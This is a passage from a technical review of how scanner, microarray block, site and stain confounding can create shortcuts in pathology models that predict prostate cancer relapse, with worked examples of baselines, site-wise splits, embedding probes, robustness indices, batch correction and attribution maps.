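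The microarray block that holds a tumour can also be linked to the patient's prognosis, because laboratories often fill blocks in the order in which tissue arrives. Stopsack, Tyekucheva and colleagues (2021), in *Extent, impact, and mitigation of batch effects in tumor biomarker studies*, examined 14 arrays with tumours from 1,448 men with prostate cancer. One laboratory had built the arrays over ten years without randomising, and prognosis varied between them. The share of tumours with a Gleason score of 8 or more ranged from 11% to 33%, and the rate of lethal disease from 2 to 16 cases per 1,000 person-years (a person-year is one man followed for one year).

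The arrays also differed in how they took up stain. Stopsack and colleagues measured 20 proteins with antibody stains and calculated the share of each protein's variation that lay between arrays. This share ranged from 1% to 48% and exceeded 10% for half of the proteins, although technicians had stained all the arrays for a given protein at the same time. Gleason score explained at most 13% of the variation in any protein. Differences between the patients don't seem to be the main cause, because the variation between arrays was about as large among men with the same grade and stage. In ten tumours with cores on more than one array, the array accounted for 30% of the variation in one protein, though the confidence interval runs from 0% to 67% because there were so few tumours.

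These percentages are for antibody stains on tissue from hospitals across the United States, so they can't be applied to haematoxylin and eosin stains at a single hospital. But the same problem could occur there, because any laboratory that adds tumours to blocks in the order they arrive may end up with blocks that differ in both outcome and appearance.

Slides from outside can also link acquisition to relapse. A cancer centre may receive them with its most difficult cases, already stained by the referring laboratory. In the melanoma study, networks identified the right institute out of four with 97.9% accuracy, even though all the slides were scanned with the same type of scanner.

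### A baseline that never sees the tissue

The check itself takes four steps.

1. List every recorded acquisition variable, such as year of surgery, year of sectioning, microarray block, scanner, stain lot, and whether the slide came from outside.
2. Tabulate the relapse rate for each value of each variable, along with the number of men excluded for short follow-up.
3. Train a simple model to predict relapse from these variables alone, and test it on other men.
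4. Split the images by block, year or scanner, train the relapse classifier again, and compare its accuracy with the result of a random split.

An invented example shows what the third step can reveal. A hospital scanned 500 patients on an old scanner, of whom 40% relapsed, and 500 on a new one, of whom 20% relapsed.

| | Relapsed | Did not relapse |
|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 200 | 300 |
| New scanner | 100 | 400 |

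Pairing each of the 300 patients who relapsed with each of the 700 who did not gives 210,000 pairs. A model that gives every patient from the old scanner one score and every patient from the new scanner a lower one ranks 200 × 400 = 80,000 of these pairs correctly. In another 200 × 300 + 100 × 400 = 100,000 pairs, both patients come from the same scanner, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half.

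AUROC = (80,000 + 50,000) / 210,000 = 13/21 ≈ 0.62

For any variable with two values there is a quicker formula:

AUROC = ½ + ½ (share of relapsed patients in the high-risk group − share of other patients in that group)

Here that is ½ + ½ (200/300 − 300/700), which again gives 13/21.

The bowel cancer data allow a similar rough calculation. Of the 243 Alicante patients left after image processing, 66 had the genetic defect. If the 7.4% rate held among the other 1,545 patients, the project alone would predict the defect with an AUROC of about 0.63. Bustos and colleagues trained their final model to ignore the project, and it reached 0.90, so most of its accuracy must have come from something else. A baseline of 0.62 would be much more worrying for relapse prediction, because the Hamburg classifiers scored only about 0.69 on familiar images.

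Even if the scanner predicts relapse in the training data, that doesn't prove the classifier used it, because a model that reads only the tissue might put many of the same pairs of patients in the right order. Calculating the classifier's AUROC separately for each scanner gives more evidence. Patients within each group share a scanner, so a model that relies only on the scanner would score 0.5. A model that scores 0.69 overall and 0.68 within each scanner gains little from the scanner. A larger gap suggests that the model may rely on the scanner, but part of the gap may be legitimate, because patients from the old scanner may really have had worse tumours, and a good classifier should rank those patients higher.

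Block identity needs more care, because it has many values. If 40 blocks hold 370 men each and the true relapse rate is 20% in all of them, the observed rates will still vary by about two percentage points. An assessor who scores each man by the observed rate of his own block will get an AUROC of about 0.54 from chance alone, because that rate includes the man's own outcome. Calculating the rates from half of the men and scoring the other half avoids this. The assessor can also shuffle the men among the blocks many times to see how strong a link chance produces, as Stopsack and colleagues did for their protein measurements.

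Tabulating one variable at a time can also miss a cue. If dark slides were associated with relapse in the 1990s and with good outcomes in the 2000s, darkness would look unrelated to relapse in the full table, but a network that also detected the decade could use darkness to predict relapse. The baseline should therefore allow interactions between variables, at least between year and each of the others.

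When year does predict relapse, adding grade and stage to the baseline helps explain why. If year then adds no predictive value, the later patients probably just had milder tumours. The classifier could still treat the pale stain of recent slides as a sign of mild disease, and so make errors in a laboratory that stains all its slides palely. Correlations of this kind are common. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues found strong dependencies between molecular markers and other clinical features in the datasets for several cancers, and the models' accuracy varied substantially with those features.

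Schmitt and colleagues recommend balancing the known variables when assembling the training set. In the scanner example, dropping 250 of the 400 patients from the new scanner who stayed well would bring the relapse rate to 40% on both scanners and the baseline to 0.5. Giving patients different weights in training achieves much the same without discarding anyone. Researchers can also vary the balance as an experiment. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) uses three training sets for telling tumour from normal tissue, in which the link between site and label is absent (50/50), partial (75/25) or complete (100/0). With two sites and equal numbers of tumour and normal images, site alone would give AUROCs of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The 75/25 set, which the study describes as having low bias, therefore contains a much stronger cue than the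 scanner in the invented example.

### Splitting by site, block or year

The baseline shows which shortcuts are available. Comparing results from different splits of the images gives some evidence of whether the classifier uses them. In a random split, men from the same block end up in both the training and the test data, so a learned link between a block's colour and high risk still helps the classifier predict relapse in the test data. If the split keeps each block entirely in one set or the other, the classifier cannot have learned the relapse rates of the test blocks.

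The best-known evidence comes from a 2021 study in which Howard and colleagues applied this idea to the hospitals that contributed to The Cancer Genome Atlas. They trained networks to predict 58 clinical, genetic and demographic characteristics across six cancers, twice for each characteristic. The first time, they split the patients randomly into three parts, keeping the characteristic equally common in each. The second time, they also kept all patients from the same hospital in the same part. The AUROC was on average 0.069 lower with the hospitals separated. Of the 56 characteristics that the networks could predict under the random split, 51 became harder to predict and 20 were no longer detectable.

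The AUROC for predicting three-year progression-free survival in head and neck cancer fell from 0.614 to 0.548, and for predicting genetic ancestry in breast cancer patients it fell from 0.798 to 0.507. Performance barely fell for predicting tumour grade or distinguishing the two main types of breast cancer. If unfamiliar stains had simply made every task harder, performance on grade should have fallen too.

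Separate networks learned to identify the hospital, with average AUROCs from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so patient mix explains little of this. The AUROC for identifying the hospital still stayed above 0.85 for every cancer with every method of colour normalisation, in which software shifts the colours of every image toward a common standard.

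Howard and colleagues also simulated a staining difference within one hospital. They took breast cancer slides from 69 patients at the University of Pittsburgh and digitally altered the stain in up to 23 of them. When all 23 were altered, a network identified them perfectly, and the most effective normalisation, which removed all colour, only lowered the AUROC to 0.934. An assessor therefore shouldn't accept colour normalisation as a sufficient fix when a baseline suggests that acquisition predicts relapse.

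Keeping groups whole when splitting the data can leave the parts with very different relapse rates. Howard and colleagues addressed this by using an optimisation program to choose which hospitals go together. For example, if four blocks of 100 men have 40, 30, 20 and 10 relapses, pairing the first with the last and the middle two with each other gives two halves with 50 relapses each. The program matched the balance of the random split for 32 of the 58 characteristics and left serious imbalances in 7, all in bowel cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed.

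Accuracy may drop after such a split because the new blocks look unfamiliar or because their patients differ. Howard and colleagues add that the split can hide a real biological association that occurs at only one hospital. Chance also affects the result. The AUROC for one rare mutation fell from 0.614 to 0.386, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Holding out a year or block can also fail to expose a shortcut. If stains grew steadily paler while relapse rates fell, a model trained on the other years would still score better by rating pale slides as low risk. Calculating the AUROC within each held-out year or block, instead of pooling them, removes most of that advantage.

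Another useful check is to look at patients who differ from most of their group. Most of the breast cancer patients from the University of Chicago had African ancestry. Networks trained on other Chicago slides were more likely than networks trained without them to misclassify Chicago patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry. There were only three such patients, but a hospital with thousands of cases could run the same check on men in a high-relapse block who did not relapse.

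*Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian, Bidgoli and colleagues, 2023) used 8,579 slides from 141 institutions to compare two networks with the same structure. One had been trained on photographs of everyday objects, the other on these archive images to recognise types of cancer. Neither had been trained to recognise institutions, but a small add-on network could use their outputs to identify which of the 24 largest contributors a slide came from, with 70% accuracy for the network trained on photographs and 86% for the one trained on cancer types. *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images* (Sildnes, Shvetsov and colleagues, 2026) has since reproduced the effect in a current foundation model.

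Dehkharghanian and colleagues interpret the extra 16 points as a sign that the cancer network exploited site differences, since the institutions contributed very different mixtures of cancers. Their comparison doesn't distinguish this from the possibility that training on any stained tissue makes a network better at telling stains apart, whether or not it uses them to recognise cancer.

Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, designed a test that comes closer. They trained networks to distinguish two lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, using images from three centres. In their worked example, they first left one centre, Asterand, out of the training data, and the network misclassified 48 of Asterand's 256 adenocarcinoma images and 149 of its 257 squamous images. They then added Asterand's squamous images to the training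 data, but not its adenocarcinoma images. Squamous errors fell to 2, while adenocarcinoma errors rose to 198.

Sensitivity can't easily explain that rise, because the network had now seen more images from Asterand. It had apparently learned to classify images with Asterand's look as squamous. The extra squamous images also made that class more common in training, which would push predictions the same way, though hardly enough to quadruple the errors. The result also varied more than the example suggests. The researchers' measure of reliance, which can reach 2, was 1.15 in the example. Over five runs with the same type of network and the same centre, it averaged 1.01 when they withheld one cancer and 0.13 when they withheld the other.

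Kheiri and colleagues linked centre and cancer type completely, so their test measures how readily a network learns a shortcut when one is available. It doesn't show whether a network trained on the original mixture learns one. For relapse, an assessor could train one model without a whole block and another without only that block's relapsed men, then check whether the second model misses more relapses in that block.

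In 2021, Dietrich and colleagues in Hamburg tried a small version of a block split. They set aside one of their 39 microarrays because of its distinctive staining and shuffled the images from the other 38 among training, validation and test sets. Different versions of their model reached AUCs (a form of AUROC that takes follow-up time into account) of 0.74 to 0.76 on the array they set aside, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 on the ordinary test set. All the men on that array came from one block, so a colour shared by the whole block could not help the model rank them.

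That is mildly reassuring about block colour, but the array held only 177 images, 36 of them from men with a recorded relapse. The standard error is roughly 0.05 by the Hanley–McNeil formula, so a true loss of several points could easily have gone unnoticed. Holding out each of the 39 arrays in turn would have given a much firmer answer from the same images.

Five years later, Witte and colleagues balanced their split by relapse but did not describe splitting by block or year. Although their training set came from a single scanner, either variable could still predict relapse in it. The hospital could check both using its existing records.

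### Variables that nobody recorded

A baseline near 0.5 rules out confounding only by the variables it included. Few archives record how long each specimen sat in formalin, which technician cut it or how worn the blade was. Schmitt and colleagues point out that even randomised trials can balance only a few chosen features, and that there might always be an artefact outside that set that correlates with the label by chance.

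Site records from different archives can't always be matched. *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026) evaluates models on slides from 54 source sites that had also supplied development data, and separately on slides from 19 that had not. The researchers also ran a test on another archive but couldn't reliably match its site codes to those of the first, so they describe the test as using separate collections and don't claim that the hospitals are different. *Multimodal AI in high-grade serous ovarian cancer*, a review of 31 studies, criticises the less careful habit of calling a held-out part of The Cancer Genome Atlas "external validation".

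Splitting by block or year gives some protection against unrecorded variables, because it also separates whatever the slides in a block or year have in common. It doesn't protect against differences between men in the same block. For example, if pathologists left specimens with large tumours in formalin for longer, fixation time would predict relapse within every block, and no split by block, year or scanner would reveal it.

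An assessor can recover part of the missing acquisition history from the images. Average colour, sharpness and file compression are easy to measure and can go into the baseline with the recorded variables. The bare glass around the tissue is the best place to measure colour, because the tissue's colour also depends on the tumour.

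## Measuring acquisition information in the image features

Hospital records show which acquisition variables could help a classifier predict relapse. The classifier can detect those variables only if its image features (embeddings) contain information about them. To test this, an assessor can train a small model to predict the hospital or scanner from the embeddings, or check whether images with similar embeddings tend to share a diagnosis or a hospital.

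### Probes for hospital and scanner

A probe is a simple classifier trained on embeddings to test whether they contain a given kind of information. The assessor leaves the foundation model unchanged, computes an embedding for every image, and trains the probe to predict the hospital instead of the disease. The probe's accuracy on images from patients not used in training, compared with guessing, shows how much hospital information it can extract. Witte and colleagues' scanner classifier is also a probe, but they used it to rank features and did not report its accuracy.

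de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, probed ten foundation models using images from The Cancer Genome Atlas. They chose five cancers and five contributing centres with enough overlap that recognising the cancer would not reveal the centre. Each of the 20 available combinations supplied ten slides, and each slide supplied ten patches, for a total of 2,000. The probes identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy. They did worse on biology: with the embeddings of the model Phikon-v2, for example, accuracy was 99.3% for the centre and 83.0% for the type of cancer.

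Some of that accuracy may come from recognising individual slides. The paper describes five-fold cross-validation but not whether all ten patches from a slide stayed in the same fold. If they didn't, a probe could identify the centre by matching a test patch to training patches from the same slide. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) tested how recognisable slides are, using nine prostate biopsies from nine patients at one Dutch hospital. Probes on seven foundation models identified the correct slide for 81% to 90% of patches, compared with 11% expected by chance. The slides differ in patient as well as stain, so these figures don't measure acquisition alone, but they do show why an assessor should keep all of a patient's images on one side of the split.

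At a single hospital, the probe would predict the microarray block, the year or the scanner. A block probe has to train and test on the same blocks, so the assessor should split each block's patients between the training and test sets. The assessor should also train a comparison model on only grade, stage and age, because a block with many severe tumours is recognisable from the disease alone.

A probe can identify the scanner by combining many directions in the embedding, even if there is no single "scanner feature" to delete. Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) make the same point about recovering gene expression with a regression in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*. Masking the features with the largest scanner weights may therefore leave the scanner just as recognisable from the others. Training a new probe to predict the scanner from the 340 unmasked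 features would test this for the Hamburg classifier. An AUROC near 0.5 would support the description "domain-independent", and an AUROC near 1 would refute it.

If a linear probe does no better than guessing, it rules out only scanner information that a weighted sum can detect. That is close to the right test for the Hamburg relapse classifier, because the classifier's score is also based on a weighted sum, and any weighted sum that clearly separated the scanners would itself be a successful probe. A classifier with more layers could use information that a linear probe misses, so its probe needs more layers too.

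### Nearest neighbours and the Robustness Index

A probe can succeed even if acquisition has only a slight effect on the embeddings. To compare its influence with that of biology, de Jong and colleagues looked at which images lie close together. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings. They counted how many of these neighbours showed the same cancer and how many came from the same centre, and added up the counts over all patches. The Robustness Index is the ratio of the two totals:

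R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

If 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its centre, the ratio for that patch is 30/40, or 0.75. A neighbour that shares both is counted in both totals.

Virchow2 scored highest, at 1.2, and was the only model above 1. UNI2-h and the original Virchow both scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. The newer versions of Virchow and UNI improved on the originals, but Phikon-v2 was worse than Phikon.

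With this mix of cancers and centres, two randomly chosen patches have about a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a centre. An embedding of pure noise would therefore score about 1, higher than every model except Virchow2, so the index is informative only alongside a measure of how well the embedding captures the disease.

De Jong and colleagues also examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its neighbours. They limited this analysis to breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied slides. If the centre had no influence, about a fifth of the neighbours with the wrong label would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest wrong-label neighbours did. Logistic regression, which can give centre information little weight, also misclassified patches more often when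 the first classifier had got them wrong because of their centre. That suggests the problem extends beyond neighbour-based classifiers, although patches that are hard to classify regardless of centre could produce the same pattern.

### PathoROB

Jonah Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published a larger benchmark, PathoROB, in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, it contains about 100,000 patches in four datasets, covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Probes identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy across 20 foundation models. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

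PathoROB uses a revised Robustness Index that leaves out two kinds of neighbour. Those that share both the class and the centre with a sample could be close to it for either reason, and those that share neither are not evidence for either explanation.

| Neighbour | Same centre | Other centre |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | ignored | counted as SO |
| Other class | counted as OS | ignored |

Index = SO / (SO + OS)

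The result lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. For example, 12 neighbours of type SO and 4 of type OS would give an index of 0.75. Neighbours from the same slide don't count.

Ebbert and Della Corte, citing a version of the study that predates its journal publication, give a range of 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models. They also report that models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. BIFOLD adds that models trained on both images and text reports were among the best.

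A model's average score can hide large differences between datasets. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports an average of 0.469 for Phikon-v2, but the model scores 0.768 on oesophagus tissue and only 0.019 on lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. The lymph node score means that about 98% of the neighbours that counted were images of the wrong class from the same hospital. H0-mini, the model used in Hamburg, averages 0.814 and has its lowest score, 0.717, on the same lymph nodes.

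These classes are much easier to see than a future relapse. Tumours of the same type usually look alike, but men with similar tumours often have different outcomes. A high PathoROB score is therefore good evidence that tissue type affects an embedding more than the hospital does, but only weak evidence that the fainter signs of relapse do too.

### The Domain Robustness Index

Witte and colleagues adapted the original index to relapse and acquisition domains, using each image's 20 nearest neighbours. Their Domain Robustness Index, or DoRI, is a difference instead of a ratio:

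DoRI = (ȳ − 1/Y) / (1/Y) − (d̄ − 1/D) / (1/D)

Here ȳ is the share of neighbours with the same relapse label and d̄ is the share from the same acquisition domain. Y and D are the numbers of labels and domains. The terms 1/Y and 1/D are the agreement that random neighbours would show if all labels and all domains were equally common. The formula simplifies to

DoRI = Y × ȳ − D × d̄

Suppose there are two labels and two domains, and neighbours share a label 60% of the time and a domain 75% of the time. Then DoRI = 2 × 0.60 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.3. The negative value is meant to show that the domain influences the embedding more than relapse does.

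The paper states that the index lies between −1 and 1. With two labels and two domains, this is true as long as neither agreement falls below one half. With all six Hamburg image sets, the index can go much lower. If every neighbour comes from the same set, the index is 2 × 0.5 − 6 × 1 = −5 when half of them share the label, and −4 when all of them do. Witte and colleagues report the index for the two scanner sets and for all six sets, but these values are not on the same scale.

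The formula also assumes that relapse and no relapse are equally common. If 25% of men relapsed, two random men would share a label with probability 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625, not 0.5. The six image sets differ in size as well, so if all their images enter the calculation, two random ones come from the same set about 23% of the time, not 17%. An embedding of pure noise should score 0, but it often doesn't:

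| Data | Label agreement by chance | Domain agreement by chance | DoRI of pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% relapse, two equal domains | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 25% relapse, two equal domains | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.25 |
| 25% relapse, the six Hamburg sets | 0.625 | 0.229 | −0.13 |

The label agreement of 0.60 in the earlier example is worse than chance at a 25% relapse rate, although it looked better than chance before. A positive DoRI on the two scanner sets could therefore come entirely from the relapse rate, and DoRI values from hospitals with different relapse rates can't be compared. Comparisons within one dataset, such as before and after masking, are safer because the chance level stays the same.

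Calculating chance agreement from the real proportions solves both problems. Each term then becomes (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance), which is 0 for random neighbours and 1 for perfect agreement. With 25% relapse and two equal domains, the label term in the example is −0.07 and the domain term is 0.50, so the corrected index is −0.57 instead of −0.3.

Twin images cause a different problem. Each core's twin scan in ScanB has the same relapse label but belongs to the other domain, so it raises the index whenever it is among the 20 neighbours. If the other 19 are random, 25% of men relapse and the two domains are equal in size, the twin raises label agreement from 0.625 to 0.644 and lowers domain agreement from 0.500 to 0.475. The index rises from 0.25 to 0.34 only because the embedding places two scans of the same tissue close together. With all six sets, a man can have up to five other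 images, all with his label and from other domains.

Witte and colleagues don't mention excluding these images. Twins could also account for part of the rise in the index after masking, because removing features that differ between scanners should bring each core closer to its own twin, even if images of different men mix no better. Recalculating the index without neighbours from the same patient would show whether they do, and it requires only the patient identifiers the group already used to split its data.

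A corrected index would still be hard to interpret for relapse. The Hamburg classifiers reach an AUROC of only about 0.69, so neighbours will probably agree on relapse little more often than chance, even in an embedding free of acquisition information. A low index may mean only that relapse is hard to see in a small core.

### Normalisation, batch correction and fine-tuning

Researchers also use these measurements to test ways of removing acquisition information. The simplest is to normalise the colours of the images before computing embeddings. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) tested Macenko normalisation, which estimates the colour of each stain separately. This reduced the slide-specificity of the embeddings by 5.5% to 20.5% depending on the model, with the smallest reduction for CONCH and the largest for PLIP. The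 embeddings also became somewhat less specific to the disease, so the method removed some useful information too.

*Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* found that Reinhard normalisation, which matches overall colour statistics, protected less well than Macenko normalisation. When site and tissue type were completely linked in the training data, several models had an AUROC near 0 after Reinhard normalisation, meaning they ranked almost every pair of test images the wrong way round. This would happen if the models relied on site and the test data reversed the link between site and tissue type.

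Batch correction works on the embeddings instead of the images. A common method, ComBat, estimates how each centre shifts and stretches every number in the embedding and reverses it. This is difficult when centres differ in their patients. Suppose one number averages 5 at a hospital where most tumours are aggressive and 3 at a hospital where few are. The gap may come partly from the stain and partly from the tumours. ComBat can try to preserve the part linked to a known label, but if all the aggressive tumours came from one hospital, no calculation could separate the effect of the stain from that of the tumours.

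Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested ComBat with six foundation models, four datasets and two ways of combining patches. They trained classifiers on data with an increasingly strong link between centre and diagnosis, then tested them on data with no such link. ComBat lowered accuracy, averaged over all strengths of the link, in 34 of the 48 combinations and raised it in 14, for an average loss of 0.63 percentage points. It often raised accuracy on lymph nodes but almost always lowered it for distinguishing two types of breast cancer.

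The PathoROB team had more success. BIFOLD reports that such corrections substantially reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors but didn't eliminate it. According to Ebbert and Della Corte, performance still dropped between centres when the team combined stain normalisation with batch correction.

Fine-tuning changes the foundation model itself. In July 2026, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reported that the average PathoROB index of ten models rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 improved the most, from 0.469 to 0.806. Before fine-tuning, its lymph node embeddings clustered partly by medical centre and not at all by whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards they clustered largely by the presence of cancer and hardly at all by centre. None of the five centres had supplied images for the fine-tuning, so the improvement was not limited to hospitals that had.

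*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, from November 2026, points out that other groups can't reproduce the July preprint because it doesn't describe its training data or procedure. The November study publishes its method and code, and trains its model on images of the same tissue under different stains and scanners. For each image, the model must find the matching location among 900 candidates that all share one other stain and scanner, so recognising the stain or scanner doesn't help. The training adjusts small added components that amount to less than 5% of the model's weights.

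The index rose for all seven models in that study, by 0.048 to 0.366, and six ended between 0.888 and 0.909. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. A separate test used the same tissue as the training but with stains and scanners that the training had left out. The models had to find the matching image among 256 candidates with a different stain, and their accuracy rose from 56–83% to 88–93%.

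A higher index doesn't guarantee better predictions. In the July study, fine-tuning raised H0-mini's index from 0.814 to 0.868, but its average score on 63 slide-level tasks, including survival prediction, rose only from 56.7 to 56.9. Other models' average scores rose more, by up to 3.4 points.

### Margins for individual images

An index pooled over a whole dataset can't show which images are the problem, and it may leave out most of the images. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that only 10% to 46% of the lymph-node images contributed to the PathoROB index, depending on the model. The index ignored each remaining image because every one of its nearest neighbours shared either both its class and its centre or neither.

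Their alternative, published in July 2026, gives every image its own score. For each image, they find the five closest images of the same class from other centres and the five closest of a different class from the same centre. They average the distances in each group and calculate

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Here d_SO is the average distance to images of the same class from other hospitals, and d_OS is the average distance to images of another class from the same hospital. If a tumour image lies 0.30 from tumours at another hospital but only 0.20 from normal tissue at its own, its margin is (0.20 − 0.30) / 0.50 = −0.2. A negative margin means that the image is closer, on average, to images that share only its hospital than to images that share only its biological class.

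Among 20 foundation models tested on the lymph nodes, the median margin ranged from −0.44 to 0.20. Virchow2 and CONCH tied for the best median, but the margin was zero or below for 12.9% of images with Virchow2 and 22.5% with CONCH. For every model on all three main datasets, the worst tenth of images had a negative average margin.

A probe is nearly as informative as the margin for choosing between models. Ranking the 20 models by how accurately a nearest-neighbour probe identified the centre gave almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by median margin, with a correlation of −0.94. The margin has the advantage that an assessor can pick out the images with the lowest values and check whether they share a block, a year or a tumour grade. Grisi and colleagues propose this use but haven't yet demonstrated it, and it works only for acquisition variables that someone recorded.

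They did test prostate tissue, using 1,000 biopsies from two centres and four models that embed whole slides. When the classes were cancer and benign tissue, only one model, PRISM, had a clearly positive median margin, 0.26. When the classes were the six possible grades, from benign to grade group 5, all four medians were negative, between −0.47 and −0.09. The grade test used a different and larger set of biopsies, so the finer classes may not fully explain the difference. But the negative margins for grade are a concern for relapse, which is probably harder to see than grade.

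### Present but not necessarily used

None of these measurements uses the relapse classifier's own weights. In an embedding with only two numbers, one might be 0 for the old scanner and 10 for the new one, while the other describes gland structure on a scale from 0 to 1. A probe would identify the scanner perfectly, and every image's nearest neighbours would come from the same scanner. But a relapse classifier that gave the scanner number a weight of zero would be unaffected by it. If the scanner number instead differed by only 0.01 between scanners, it would barely change which images were neighbours, but a classifier could still give it a large weight.

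Strong traces of acquisition can coexist with good predictions in real models too. In Ebbert and Della Corte's test of seven models, a probe identified the source slide most accurately from the features of HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, and was right for 90.3% of patches. HistoEncoder was also the best at recognising Gleason patterns on slides it had not trained on, with 59.7% accuracy compared with 47.2% for Virchow2. Choosing the model with the least slide information would therefore have meant rejecting the most accurate one, although nine slides are too few for a firm ranking.

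The measurements are better at predicting how much accuracy a classifier loses when a shortcut is available. Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which centre and class were increasingly linked. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 when the test images came from the same centres as the training images. Choosing a foundation model with a higher margin can therefore reduce the risk of a shortcut, but only testing a particular relapse classifier's predictions can show whether it has learned one.

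A good median margin doesn't rule out errors for some patients. H0-mini's median margin on the lymph nodes was 0.17, close to the best, but 18% of the images had a margin of zero or below. If such images in a relapse study came mainly from one microarray block, the classifier could misjudge many of the men in that block while its overall AUROC hardly changed.

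## Examining the image regions that activate the model most

To see what a relapse classifier does with an embedding, researchers usually make pictures of its high-activation regions, the parts of an image to which the model or one of its features responds most strongly. These pictures are good at revealing a cue that sits in one spot, such as a printed label or a piece of bare glass, but poor at revealing differences in stain, section thickness or scanner sharpness, which change the look of the tumour itself. Researchers often conclude that a model has learned biology if its high-activation regions contain tumour, but it may be responding to those differences instead.

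### How to read the colours

An attention map, made from a model with attention pooling, colours each patch by its weight in the average embedding. The weights add up to 1. *Post-hoc Interpretation of Deep Learning-based Survival Model on Colorectal Cancer* (Le, 2026), a master's thesis from Turku, uses dark red for the highest attention and blue for the lowest.

Red in such a map doesn't mean high risk. If a linear classifier follows the pooling, its score before conversion to a probability is

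w · z̄ + b = a₁(w · z₁) + a₂(w · z₂) + … + b

where a₁ is the attention on the first patch and z₁ is its embedding. Each patch contributes its attention multiplied by w · z, which can be negative. In an invented image with three patches:

| Patch | Attention | w · z | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | +2 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | +4 | +0.4 |

The attention map would show patch 1 in red, although it is the only patch that lowers the predicted risk. Patch 3 would be blue, although it adds nearly as much risk as patch 2. Attention therefore shows where the model draws information from, but not whether that information raises or lowers the predicted risk. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) and *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel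 Histopathology* (2025) both criticise attention maps as unfaithful to how a model reaches its decision.

Mapping each patch's contribution avoids this problem. Witte and colleagues' Hamburg relapse classifier averages its patches without attention, so each patch contributes the weighted sum of its unmasked features divided by the number of patches. A map of those values would show exactly how much each patch raises or lowers the score.

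Gradient maps show how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. The simplest version shows the gradient's absolute value, so increasing a pixel that looks bright on the map could raise or lower the score. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one.

Grad-CAM works on the coarse grid inside a convolutional network, usually in its last convolutional layer. That layer has many channels, A₁, A₂ and so on, each of which responds to some pattern at each position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over all positions in a channel to get that channel's weight, α, and then combines the channels:

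map = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

The standard map shows only what raises the score for the chosen class, because ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It has the same resolution as the grid. *Explaining Digital Pathology Models via Clustering Activations* (Bajger, Obdržálek and colleagues, 2025) examines a prostate cancer detector that turns a tile of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32, so each grid square is about 5.5 micrometres across.

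Layer-wise relevance propagation gives finer maps. It divides the model's output among the units of the previous layer, then repeats this backwards until every pixel has a share. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019) colours a pixel red if it is evidence for the class "cancer" and blue if it is evidence against it. In an attention map, blue instead means that the patch had little weight.

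To show which image regions activate a feature most, software computes the feature's activity on every patch in a dataset and displays the few patches with the highest activity, without added colours. These patches illustrate what the feature responds to, but not how it affects the prediction, which depends on the weight that the relapse classifier gives it.

An activation atlas is meant to show the full range of features a model responds to in a single picture. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues made atlases for the foundation model UNI in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026). They recorded the activity in one of UNI's middle layers for every training patch and used t-SNE to arrange the patches on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They divided the map into a grid of 10 by 10 or 20 by 20 cells and averaged the activity in each cell. For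 each average, they started from a random image and adjusted it 8,192 times until it produced nearly the same activity in the model. The atlas is the grid of these synthetic images. A related method, class visualisation, adjusts an image until the score for one class is as high as possible.

Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, labelled the images. Gustav and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For nine types of bowel tissue, kappa was 0.75 on real images, 0.58 on atlas images and 0.31 on class visualisations. On atlases of cancers, it was 0.82 for broad groups but only 0.11 for finer subtypes. Relapse has no agreed appearance, so pathologists would probably struggle to interpret an atlas of a relapse classifier. Gustav and colleagues describe the images as representations of concepts, not faithful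 reconstructions of how the model decides.

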